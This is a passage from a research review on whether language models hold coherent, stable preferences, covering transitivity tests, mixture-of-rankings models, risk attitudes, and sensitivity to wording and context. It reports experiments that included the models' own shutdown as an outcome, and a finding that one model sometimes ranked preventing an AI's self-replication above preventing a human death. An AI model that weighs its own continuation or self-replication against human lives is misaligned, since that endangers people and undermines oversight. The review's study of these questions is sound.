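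The critic and Mazeika disagreed most sharply about whether these experiments can show that a model acts to maximise utility. The critic objected that they cannot, because the model only answers questions. Mazeika pointed to the open-ended questions and argued that for a language model, saying something is in effect doing it. The critic replied that scenarios such as a burning painting are hypothetical, and that a capable model can tell a questionnaire from a real emergency.

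## Tests of whether one ranking explains the choices

A scale fitted to a model's choices can predict nine in ten of them even when the rest follow a pattern. One ranking plus some noise describes the model well if its few inconsistent answers are random, but if they follow a pattern, the model may have several rankings or none. Economists have long looked for such patterns in what people buy, and researchers have adapted their methods to language models.

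### Budgets and prices

A shopper has $10 to spend on apples and bread. On Monday an apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $2, and she buys five loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys five apples. Five apples would have cost only $5 on Monday, and so would five loaves on Tuesday, so each day she could have bought the other option and had money left. If she always wants more rather than less, Monday's purchase means that she prefers five loaves to five apples, and Tuesday's means the reverse.

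The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious they are. A purchase is counted as evidence of preference only over bundles that cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. She spent $10 each time and each bundle she rejected cost $5, so the contradiction disappears when e falls to 0.5, and her index is 0.5. If the rejected bundles had cost $9.80 each, her index would have been 0.98, close to the perfect score of 1.

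By Afriat's theorem, a set of purchases obeys the axiom exactly when some utility function could have produced it. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model that passes will also pass any other test of this kind of rationality on the same data. But passing doesn't show what the model is pursuing, since a shopper who always splits her money equally between two goods, without considering what she wants, also gets a perfect score of 1.

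In 2023, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose from budget sets, an early use of the method on language models that Andrews cites. They found that its choices were largely consistent with a utility function, and more consistent than those of human subjects, but the scores depended on how they phrased the problem.

### Strong and weak transitivity

Most studies of language models use pairs of options instead of budgets, and a model may answer the same pair differently from one run to the next, so transitivity has to be defined by how often the model picks each option. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger of the two frequencies. A model that picks A over C 60% of the time breaks only the strong rule. At 40%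 it breaks both, because it then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A more often than not.

The strong rule follows if the options lie on one scale and the same amount of noise disturbs each of them. If A, B and C lie in that order, A is at least as far from C as from B, so noise should reverse the choice between A and C no more often than the choice between A and B.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this picture on seven open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used four sets of 50 items:

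- jokes, where the model picks the funnier one;
- pedestrians from the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars, where the model picks the person to sacrifice;
- US cities, where it picks the one with the larger population;
- radioactive isotopes, where it picks the one with the longer half-life.

Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in a set, in both orders and under four versions of the prompt, with random letters as labels. The last two sets serve as a control because their questions have correct answers, so any pattern that appears there can be explained without appealing to values.

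Some violations will occur by chance, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how many to expect from a single noisy ranking. They scored each item by its average win rate against the other 49 and fitted a rising curve that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, then compared the real and simulated answers by their average shortfall. If A should beat C at least 80% of the time but does so only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 0.2.

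In nearly every combination of model and dataset, the real answers fell short by more than the simulated ones. The excess remained in separate analyses of each prompt and each presentation order, so order effects or sensitivity to wording cannot account for it. The typical excess was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is detectable but too small to matter in practice.

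### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that these inconsistencies come from combining several consistent rankings. For example, a model might have three rankings and use one at random, with equal probability, each time it answers a question.

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
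| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |

Across three rankings, A beats B in two, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The totals form a cycle, although none of the rankings contains one. Voting theorists have known for centuries that an electorate of consistent voters can produce this paradox. Chawla and colleagues argue that a language model resembles an electorate because it has learned from millions of authors with incompatible values, and they call the result a "parliament of thoughts".

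Their statistical model has up to five rankings. Each ranking k has a weight, which is the chance that it governs a given answer, and a score θ for every item. When ranking k is in use, the probability of picking item i over item j is

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) · 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

Here α is the share of answers that amount to a coin toss, and the rest follow the scores. α can differ between rankings. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings. Two rankings with equal weight count as 2.0, while weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4 because the second ranking contributes little.

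| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

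*The fitting procedure did not settle properly.

The counts near five are not very reliable, because the method allows at most five rankings and recovered five poorly from artificial data. Still, the extra rankings capture more than noise. When Chawla and colleagues held out some pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the held-out pairs, the mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

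The method can find several rankings when the answers reflect several points of view, as the human answers do. One ranking, with 59% of the weight, places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, places doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking on this task, which resembles the first.

When ranking US cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Population is a matter of fact, so these differences aren't evidence of plural values. Chawla and colleagues call such cases "structured confusion" and reserve the language of plural values for moral and aesthetic questions. But the statistics look the same in both cases, and only the topic differs. Conflicting rankings on moral questions, such as what happens to executives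 in traffic dilemmas, could therefore also reflect confusion.

### What the violations rule out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. This doesn't rule out a single ranking with noise that differs between outcomes. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives every outcome its own variance, and unequal variances alone can break strong transitivity.

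Suppose options A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. B beats C practically every time. A beats B only 54% of the time and C only 58% of the time, because its average leads of 1 and 2 are small relative to its standard deviation. The strong rule requires A to beat C nearly always, so the shortfall is about 0.42, even though all the choices come from one utility scale on which A has the highest mean. Something similar could happen if a model rates a vague or unfamiliar option differently on every run.

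No Thurstonian scale can fit a majority cycle like the one in the three-ranking example. Chawla and colleagues report at least one such cycle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. However, their main measure combines cycles with milder violations that uneven noise could produce, so it does not measure how often no single scale can fit the choices.

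The mixture does not explain every violation either. Gemma 4 31B broke strong transitivity on the Moral Machine by more than expected by chance, with a typical excess of 0.033, although the method found only one ranking there. Gemma 3 12B did the same on half-lives and city populations. These cases might be due to uneven noise, or to the model comparing people by age in one pair and by occupation in the next. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence, from reasoning traces or from inside the network, that the rankings exist.

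It also matters when a model would switch rankings. Each comparison came from a separate run, so the model could be keeping to one ranking per conversation, or it could equally be switching from one question to the next. In the first case, a user would see consistent choices within each conversation, and if preferences belong to a single conversation, there would be nothing to explain. Putting several comparisons into one conversation would help to separate these possibilities, though the model could then keep its later answers consistent by reading its earlier ones.

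### Irrelevant alternatives

Adding an unwanted option should not change a choice between the others, a principle economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) ran an early test of it in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*. They had five models rank the four answers to exam questions, then removed one answer and asked again. The order of the remaining answers often changed, and it changed most when they removed the correct answer. Because the questions had correct answers, the results are better evidence of how models guess than of what they prefer.

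In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used questions without a correct answer. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how far the return may stray from the expected one. A model had to reply with a single letter, so it could not write out any reasoning first. For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each letter directly from the network.

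The models did very well on some of the requirements. All twelve always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both. When Buchanan and Foster gradually improved a portfolio from worse than another to better, every model passed through a point of indifference, as continuity requires. Eleven of the twelve scored above 0.95 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

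The models did poorly on two other tests. When offered two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one of the letters labelling them. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals, the odds between the originals changed. If a model picks A four times as often as B before the addition and nine times as often after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 2.25. The index for this test is 2 / (1 + factor), which is about 0.62 in this example, and 1 means no change. Scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a factor of about 15, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

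A fifteenfold change in the odds may barely change what a model chooses. A model that picks A 99.9% of the time will still pick it 98.5% of the time after its odds fall by a factor of 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not, and that the instability shows only when the model is close to indifferent.

The index also gives misleadingly good scores to models that hardly respond to the options. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model reacts to a given difference in utility, and among the open-weight models, those with the weakest reactions mostly have the best scores.

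| Model | Identical options | Irrelevant option added | Strength of reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best score on both tests but reacts by far the least to the options. A model that made every choice at random, with even odds, would score a perfect 1 on both. So a high score is good evidence of a stable preference only if the model also responds clearly to the options.

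### Prices that do not add up

Prices can show how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better, so a model has more ways to contradict itself when it gives prices than when it gives a ranking. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a traveller or tenant and asked for dollar amounts on that person's behalf. One kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. The other described two offers with their listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

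The answers to the two kinds of question should be consistent. Suppose a model puts the person's limit at $300 for a hotel room listed at $250, and at $260 for another listed at $180. The first room is listed $50 below the person's limit and the second $80 below. If the model is asked to compare the offers directly, it should say that the second room could cost $30 more and still be as good a deal as the first. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation would not be mistaken for a contradiction.

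Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, they pointed clearly to different offers, so the room a customer got would have depended on which question the booking agent asked. Ford and colleagues also fitted one set of values to all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

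Qwen 3.6 27B had the lowest rate of significant disagreement but was not the most consistent model, since it also had the largest remaining error on hotels. Its answers probably varied so much from run to run that even large disagreements could have arisen by chance.

These are judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they do not show directly that a model's own preferences are incoherent. They do show that a capable model can be given a fixed description and still fail to answer from one set of values, as both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed to do. People can be inconsistent too. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students ranked bets one way when pricing them and another way when choosing between them. Ford and colleagues note that nobody has yet put their questions to people, so it is unknown whether the models are less consistent than people.

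### The ladder test

Mazeika and colleagues found very few cycles among randomly drawn outcomes, but random outcomes are usually far apart in value. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, compared outcomes that were closer in value. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote six variations on each, three better and three worse, by changing one property. MINT Lab's summary for general readers, also titled *Incoherent Values?*, gives the example "A human is happy for ten minutes". Its variations range from a faint flicker of contentment to happiness more intense than any the person has ever felt.

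When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then compared every rung with 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder, asking about each pair 20 times. If stronger happiness is better than weaker happiness, a model should choose the stronger over an outcome such as saving an alligator's life at least as often as it chooses the weaker. A run of seven rungs passes if the model never chooses a higher rung less often than the one below it. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of runs passed. When the alternative was saving the alligator, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, one of the best scorers, chose happiness less often at two of the six steps up the ladder.

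The main result is the gap between 97.3% and 59.5%. The models can identify the better rung but often fail to apply that ranking in other comparisons. Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% of the time. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, most of all the smallest, from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%. Failures were most common in ladders about religion and personal freedom and least common in those about saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training texts.

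How incoherent these choices are depends on the size of the dips. A run fails if there is even one small dip across its seven rungs, but a fall from 90% to 80% creates no cycle, because the model still picks the ladder option most of the time. A curve that can only rise fits the frequencies with an average R² of 0.93 out of a possible 1, so most runs do rise overall. GLM-4.5 Base, a network without post-training, passed only 10.1% of the time, partly because Ajayi and colleagues read its preferences from exact probabilities, where the slightest dip counts. The best rising curve still fitted those preferences with an R² of 0.96.

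But the rule is lenient toward flat lines, which never fall, so a model that would save the alligator whatever the human felt passes every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the smallest share of runs with a statistically reliable trend, 58%. Some of its passes may come from choices that don't change from rung to rung. It also wrote the ladders, which could have helped it.

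The results of the ladder test and the fitted scale are compatible. Ajayi and colleagues predicted held-out choices well using only the rung and the identity of the fixed outcome, much as Mazeika and colleagues predicted choices from fitted utilities. A scale that is accurate about large differences but unreliable about small ones would produce both results. Such a scale supports the claim that models have broad preferences, but it undermines any use that relies on small differences, such as the exchange rates between lives.

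### Steady attitudes to risk

The newest models make some of their steadiest choices about risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in an imaginary game) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They presented each offer 50 times and found the sure amount at which each model switches from the gamble to the guaranteed tokens. A model that switches at a low amount is risk-averse, since it gives up expected tokens to avoid uncertainty. They repeated the measurement with the options reversed, other answer formats, 37 rewordings and 31 added remarks that should make no difference, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer.

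Changing the order of the options or rewording the question shifted the switching points of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 by less than a hundredth of a token, and changing the answer format shifted them by at most 0.19 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was much less steady, with shifts of 0.4 to 1.5 tokens. Across five generations of OpenAI models, newer and larger models were generally steadier. They also became less averse to risk. The full-size model's switching point rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.49 in GPT-5.6, which is risk-neutral on this scale of whole tokens.

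Mikaelson and colleagues think that the two trends have one cause. Half of 20 is 10 regardless of the question's wording, so a model that calculates the expected value and picks the larger number will be both neutral and steady. In support of this, older models came closer to neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. In a wider set of scenarios, newer models also more often wrote out only the calculation. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the pattern of choices.

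One reason to doubt that a stable procedure is a stable preference is that the model may be doing arithmetic. It would also answer "10" every time it was asked whether 9 or 10 is larger, and nobody would conclude from this that it prefers 10.

A model that can calculate expected value doesn't necessarily choose by it. Most older models also calculated it, usually correctly, but then chose differently because of some feature of the story. Claude Opus 5 still does this. In one scenario, it managed a pension fund for teachers, noted that the riskier fund had the higher expected return, and chose the safer one because a shortfall would hurt people who could not recover from it. A model that always chooses the option with the highest expected value therefore has a disposition that others lack, though the disposition may concern how to decide more than a preference for particular outcomes.

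*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes (2026)* reports that models with similar scores on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge differed in how much risk they took, and that their order from cautious to bold stayed the same across three tasks. This is another reason to doubt that attitudes to risk depend only on arithmetic or other abilities. The results could be explained by each model having its own habitual procedure.

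The procedure has limits even in the steadiest models. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. It and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became strongly risk-averse when the choice concerned a pension fund. All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments were risk-averse, which is consistent with the pension-fund result, though those models were older and had no room to calculate. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to a chosen level of risk aversion with high precision, so a steady attitude toward risk is not necessarily hard to change.

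A model can also choose consistently without maximising expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a low result triggers a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models were risk-averse in these scenarios, and rewording moved their switching points by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale where 0.5 is neutral, probably because one rule, never risk the disaster, settles every version of the question. In similar scenarios where a low result was just a smaller number, models had to judge for themselves how much a loss mattered, and rewording moved the switching points by 0.15 to 0.24.

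## The same choice in different wordings and settings

A stable preference should survive changes that give the model no reason to choose differently. If a model would rather write a poem than sort a list of names, it should still choose the poem when the poem is listed second, when the options are labelled X and Y, when the question says "do you prefer" instead of "would you rather", and when another answer is drawn at a different temperature. But its preference may depend on who asks and what the answer is for. The model could reasonably switch if the poem were for a stranger's funeral, or if the person asking needed the list within the hour, because those details change what it is choosing between.

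Some rewordings may also change the choice itself. A faithful translation should make no difference, but a word such as "freedom" may have different associations in another language. "Which would you put first?" could mean "Which do you prefer?" or be a question about alphabetical order.

### Checks that the fitted utilities passed

Mazeika and colleagues mostly checked their utilities against changes that should not matter. They translated the prompts into seven languages, varied the capitalisation, phrasing and option labels, and put unrelated text before the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues report in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) that the utilities stayed coherent through all of these checks, so the choices don't depend on one English sentence or a bias towards one option label. The unrelated text comes closest to a change of setting, but it doesn't give the model a task, and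 a model that ignores such text might still choose differently when it is writing a speech.

Rare choices may be more sensitive to language than broad rankings. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate a border conflict described in French 6.4% of the time when the prompt framed the options as losses and 3.3% when it framed them as gains. Both rates were well above those for the English scenarios. The paper attributes the difference to language, but the English scenarios included a dispute over a trade route, so the change in plot may explain some of the difference.

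Changing the available answers can matter more than changing the wording. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell mainly studied surveys that score models on cultural values, and they found the results unstable across formats. In an extreme case, GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappeared once the model could answer "No preference". Claims about a model's cultural values should therefore be based on answers collected both with and without a neutral option.

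### Fifty wordings of one question

A preference that stays the same across a few paraphrases may still change under others. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, used a language model to paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" into a set of 50 prompts. They asked five models to choose between the items in 200 pairs of first names, 200 pairs of numbers and about 200 pairs of invented city names. Each pair appeared in both orders and all 50 wordings, which gave about 20,000 comparisons per model for each of the three sets.

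Averaged over the wordings, the models' preferences were clear and similar. The models picked the larger number in 70% to 79% of pairs and the more common 2020 baby name in 65% to 75%. They also leaned toward names with soft, rounded sounds, which linguists call "bouba" sounds after an invented word that people tend to match with round shapes.

Individual wordings strengthened or weakened these preferences. Each wording's result is based on about 400 comparisons, so chance alone would give the 50 results a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the spread was larger than chance would produce for all 21 preferences that Blumer and colleagues plotted, and it was generally widest for numbers. One outlier came from asking which name the model "would put first", because it nearly always gave the name that came first in the alphabet. "Please identify your preferred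 option" was sometimes an outlier too, for no obvious reason. The model seemed to choose the first option more often when the prompt was a command than when it was a question.

Order effects also varied with the type of item being compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed option in 82% of comparisons between names but 63% of those between numbers. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no effect of order on names and picked the first-listed city only 39% of the time. A single correction for position, estimated across all kinds of questions, would therefore not fully remove the effect. Showing every pair in both orders avoids this problem.

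A model has little reason to prefer the number 412 to 587, and a small influence can decide a choice between nearly equal options. These results are therefore weak evidence about choices where the model has a strong preference, but better evidence against relying on one wording when the options are close.

### News articles, Reddit posts and vlogs

Trhlik and colleagues varied the kind of text the model was writing when it made its choice, which might reasonably affect what it chose. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog (video diary) script, and a neutral version with only the question. A line before the options stated what the model was writing, and one after them instructed it to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens and then had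 to pick an option.

In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South. Four questions were matters of taste: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. Two had a factual basis: which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. Each model answered every question about all 105 pairs of countries, in both orders, 20 times per context. This experiment and a second one on utilities produced over 1.2 million choices in total.

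For each model, question and pair of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed by more than chance. They did in 111 of 300 tests, or 37%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also compared context with paraphrase and temperature:

| What changed | Significant tests | Average move in a ranking of 15 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) | 1.03 places* | 0.924 |
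| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0.36 places | 0.985 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | 0.20 to 0.54 places | 0.976 to 0.993 |

*Questions of taste only.

The percentages are the shares of statistical tests that came out significant, so the 37% for context doesn't mean that context changed 37% of the choices. At the threshold used, about 5% of tests come out significant by chance, so the figure for temperature is what we would expect if temperature had no effect. Three of the 30 paraphrase tests were significant, which is not far above chance either, although a separate test on the countries' ranks found a small effect of wording. Context clearly had a larger effect, but on average it moved a country by about one place.

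The comparison may also understate the effect of paraphrasing, because Trhlik and colleagues tried only one alternative set of prompts, in which the model was, for example, "producing" a news article. A few of Blumer and colleagues' 50 wordings had much larger effects than the rest, and a test of only one alternative could easily miss a wording like that.

The effects of context were systematic, however. They appeared again with the alternative wording and at lower temperatures, and they ran in a common direction. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favours the Global North and treated this as a built-in feature of generative AI. In Trhlik and colleagues' questions of taste, Llama 3.3 70B ranked northern countries an average of 2.7 places above southern ones in the neutral context, but only 0.7 places above in the vlog. All five models shifted toward the South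 in the vlog and toward the North in the neutral context, relative to their own averages. Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the South overall on these questions. An audit that uses only the neutral context therefore measures each model near the northern end of its range.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest number of statistically significant differences between contexts (33 of 60), and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest (15). Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context grows with capability. But within a context, Claude often made the same choice almost every time, and shifts are easier to detect when choices are that consistent. The trend may therefore partly reflect how easily the test detects shifts in each model.

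Context also changed how much the order of the options mattered. In the neutral context, Claude gave the same answer in both orders in 92% of trials, but when it was writing a Reddit post, this fell to 72%. A model that passes an order check on the bare question may therefore fail the same check when the question is part of a task.

### Fifty outcomes in five contexts

In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues applied the utility-fitting method in the same five contexts. They used 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths prevented in seven regions of the world, animals saved, nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. They compared all 1,225 pairs in both orders, ten times each, and fitted a separate Thurstonian scale for each context.

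The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The two figures are compatible, as the formula for Spearman's rank correlation shows:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of outcomes and d is how many places each one moves. If all 50 outcomes moved four places, ρ would still be 1 − (6 × 50 × 16) / 124,950, or about 0.96. The outcomes actually moved 2.5 places on average. Each outcome also had ten chances to count as changed, one for every pair of contexts. Of all the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant.

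The broad order of values thus holds across contexts. Every model ranks nuclear war near the bottom, whatever it is writing. The changes are mostly between items ranked close together, as in the ladder test, where models were reliable only about large differences.

Outcomes about world events were the most stable, moving 1.4 places on average, compared with 2.9 for human lives and 3.1 for animals. Trhlik and colleagues think context matters most where a question has no objective answer. The spacing of the outcomes could also explain much of this pattern, as they partly acknowledge. A nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease are very far apart, whereas preventing one death in Europe and preventing one in Latin America are presumably close. Small groups also exaggerate instability. Only four outcomes concern self-preservation, so swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation within that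 group from 1 to 0.8, which was Claude's lowest score there.

When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one human death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. This change in rank would matter to anyone relying on these results for safety.

### Exchange rates as ratios

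Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates between outcomes shift 2.47-fold across contexts, but they calculated these rates differently than Mazeika and colleagues did. They set the utility of "no change from the current state" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's, ignoring minus signs. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the five contexts' ratios by the smallest. The 2.47 figure is the average of the five models' medians, which range from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude.

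A ratio of utilities depends on where zero is set, while the logarithmic rate depends only on the difference between two utilities. The table compares them using invented utilities and a slope of 0.5 for both goods. The last column shows how many units of B are worth one unit of A.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Ratio | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
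| "No change" becomes 1 point less attractive | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| B is close to zero | 2.0 | 0.10 | 20 | 45 |
| B is slightly closer to zero | 2.0 | 0.05 | 40 | 49 |

In the second row, the model's preference between A and B hasn't changed, but the ratio has. This could well happen in practice, since Mistral ranked "no change" much lower when writing a Reddit post. In the last two rows, a tiny move near zero doubles the ratio, while the logarithmic rate rises by about a tenth. For Mistral, the ratio for one in 20 pairs of outcomes shifted by a factor of more than 155, probably because the divisors were near zero rather than because its preferences changed enormously. Ignoring minus signs can also hide a real change. If B goes from 0.1 to −0.1, it goes from better than no change to worse, but the ratio stays the same.

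The ratio doesn't give a number of lives either. If preventing one death in region A has twice the utility of preventing one in region B, it equals preventing two deaths in B only if preventing two there has twice the utility of preventing one. The experiment tested only one quantity for each region, so it could not check this. Dividing by the utility of $1 million or $100 million, which is presumably well away from zero, gave a typical 1.89-fold shift for human lives. That figure is more trustworthy, but it means a near doubling in dollars only if utility rises in proportion to money.

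Some of the shift also depends on letting the model write before answering. When Qwen had to answer immediately, its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36. Trhlik and colleagues ran their paraphrase and temperature comparisons only on the country questions, so there is no baseline for how far the ratios would move without a change of context. The changes in rank are better evidence that context matters, because they don't depend on where zero lies.

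### Plans already in place

Rewording a case can also change its facts. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026) gave chatbots the same policy trade-offs once as a new plan and once as a plan already in place. The chatbots supported 70% of the existing plans and 34% of the new ones, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

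ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports tests of six chatbots on 24 basic scenarios, which combined four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. The size of the trade-off ran from 1% to 100% in steps of one, and each chatbot received 4,800 prompts. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so they seem to share this tendency to favor the status quo. Questions about recipes and home heating showed no clear sign of it.

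This does not necessarily show an inconsistent preference about birds and turbines, because there are reasons to support an existing plan when the case is close. Repealing a policy takes effort, people may have planned around it, and its existence suggests that somebody once found it worthwhile. These reasons explain less convincingly why support doubled across trade-offs of every size, particularly since the turbine prompts, as ScholarPeer describes them, mentioned no such considerations.

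The chatbot also said no to both of the staffer's proposals, so a general tendency to answer "no" could produce the same result. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models favoured inaction and also favoured answering "no", even when the reworded question was logically equivalent.

Other designs avoid the yes-or-no format. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), 24 simulated people chose among four ways to split a safety budget between roads and cars, with each split presented in turn as the current one. The models favoured whichever split was current, though GPT-4o did so less, and a habit of saying "no" cannot explain this. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a similar method with two options. It swaps which option is labelled the status quo and counts a bias only if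 the model prefers the labelled option both times. Either method would show how much of the climate result comes from the status quo itself.

### Differences between models

Shifts within a model are easier to judge when compared with the differences between models. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models where a traveller of a given age and education would fly. Each model assigned probabilities to 300 US airports, up to 20 times per prompt. Each model's most likely destinations stabilized quickly, but they often differed from those of other models.

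Huang and colleagues measured these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The divergence was 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes and 0.13 to 0.33 between versions of the prompt. The versions included changes to the traveller's background and the season as well as the wording, so the effect of wording alone may be smaller. The models were predicting somebody else's choice, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in skill. Over 20 runs from one airport, Llama 8B named 100 destinations and the 70B model named 32.

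Tests of political opinion give similar results. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in scores and phrasing less than 2%. Such results support comparisons between models better than they support absolute descriptions of any one model, because a task such as writing a vlog could shift every model's score in the same direction without changing their order.

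Even the order of the models can change between contexts. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write freely on 100 topics in the five contexts and used classifiers to score the texts for emotions and personality traits. The average agreement in the models' order was 0.66, where 1 means the same order in every context. The scores varied very little, typically by about 0.3 percentage points from a reference text, so small changes were enough to reorder the models.

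### What a shift could mean

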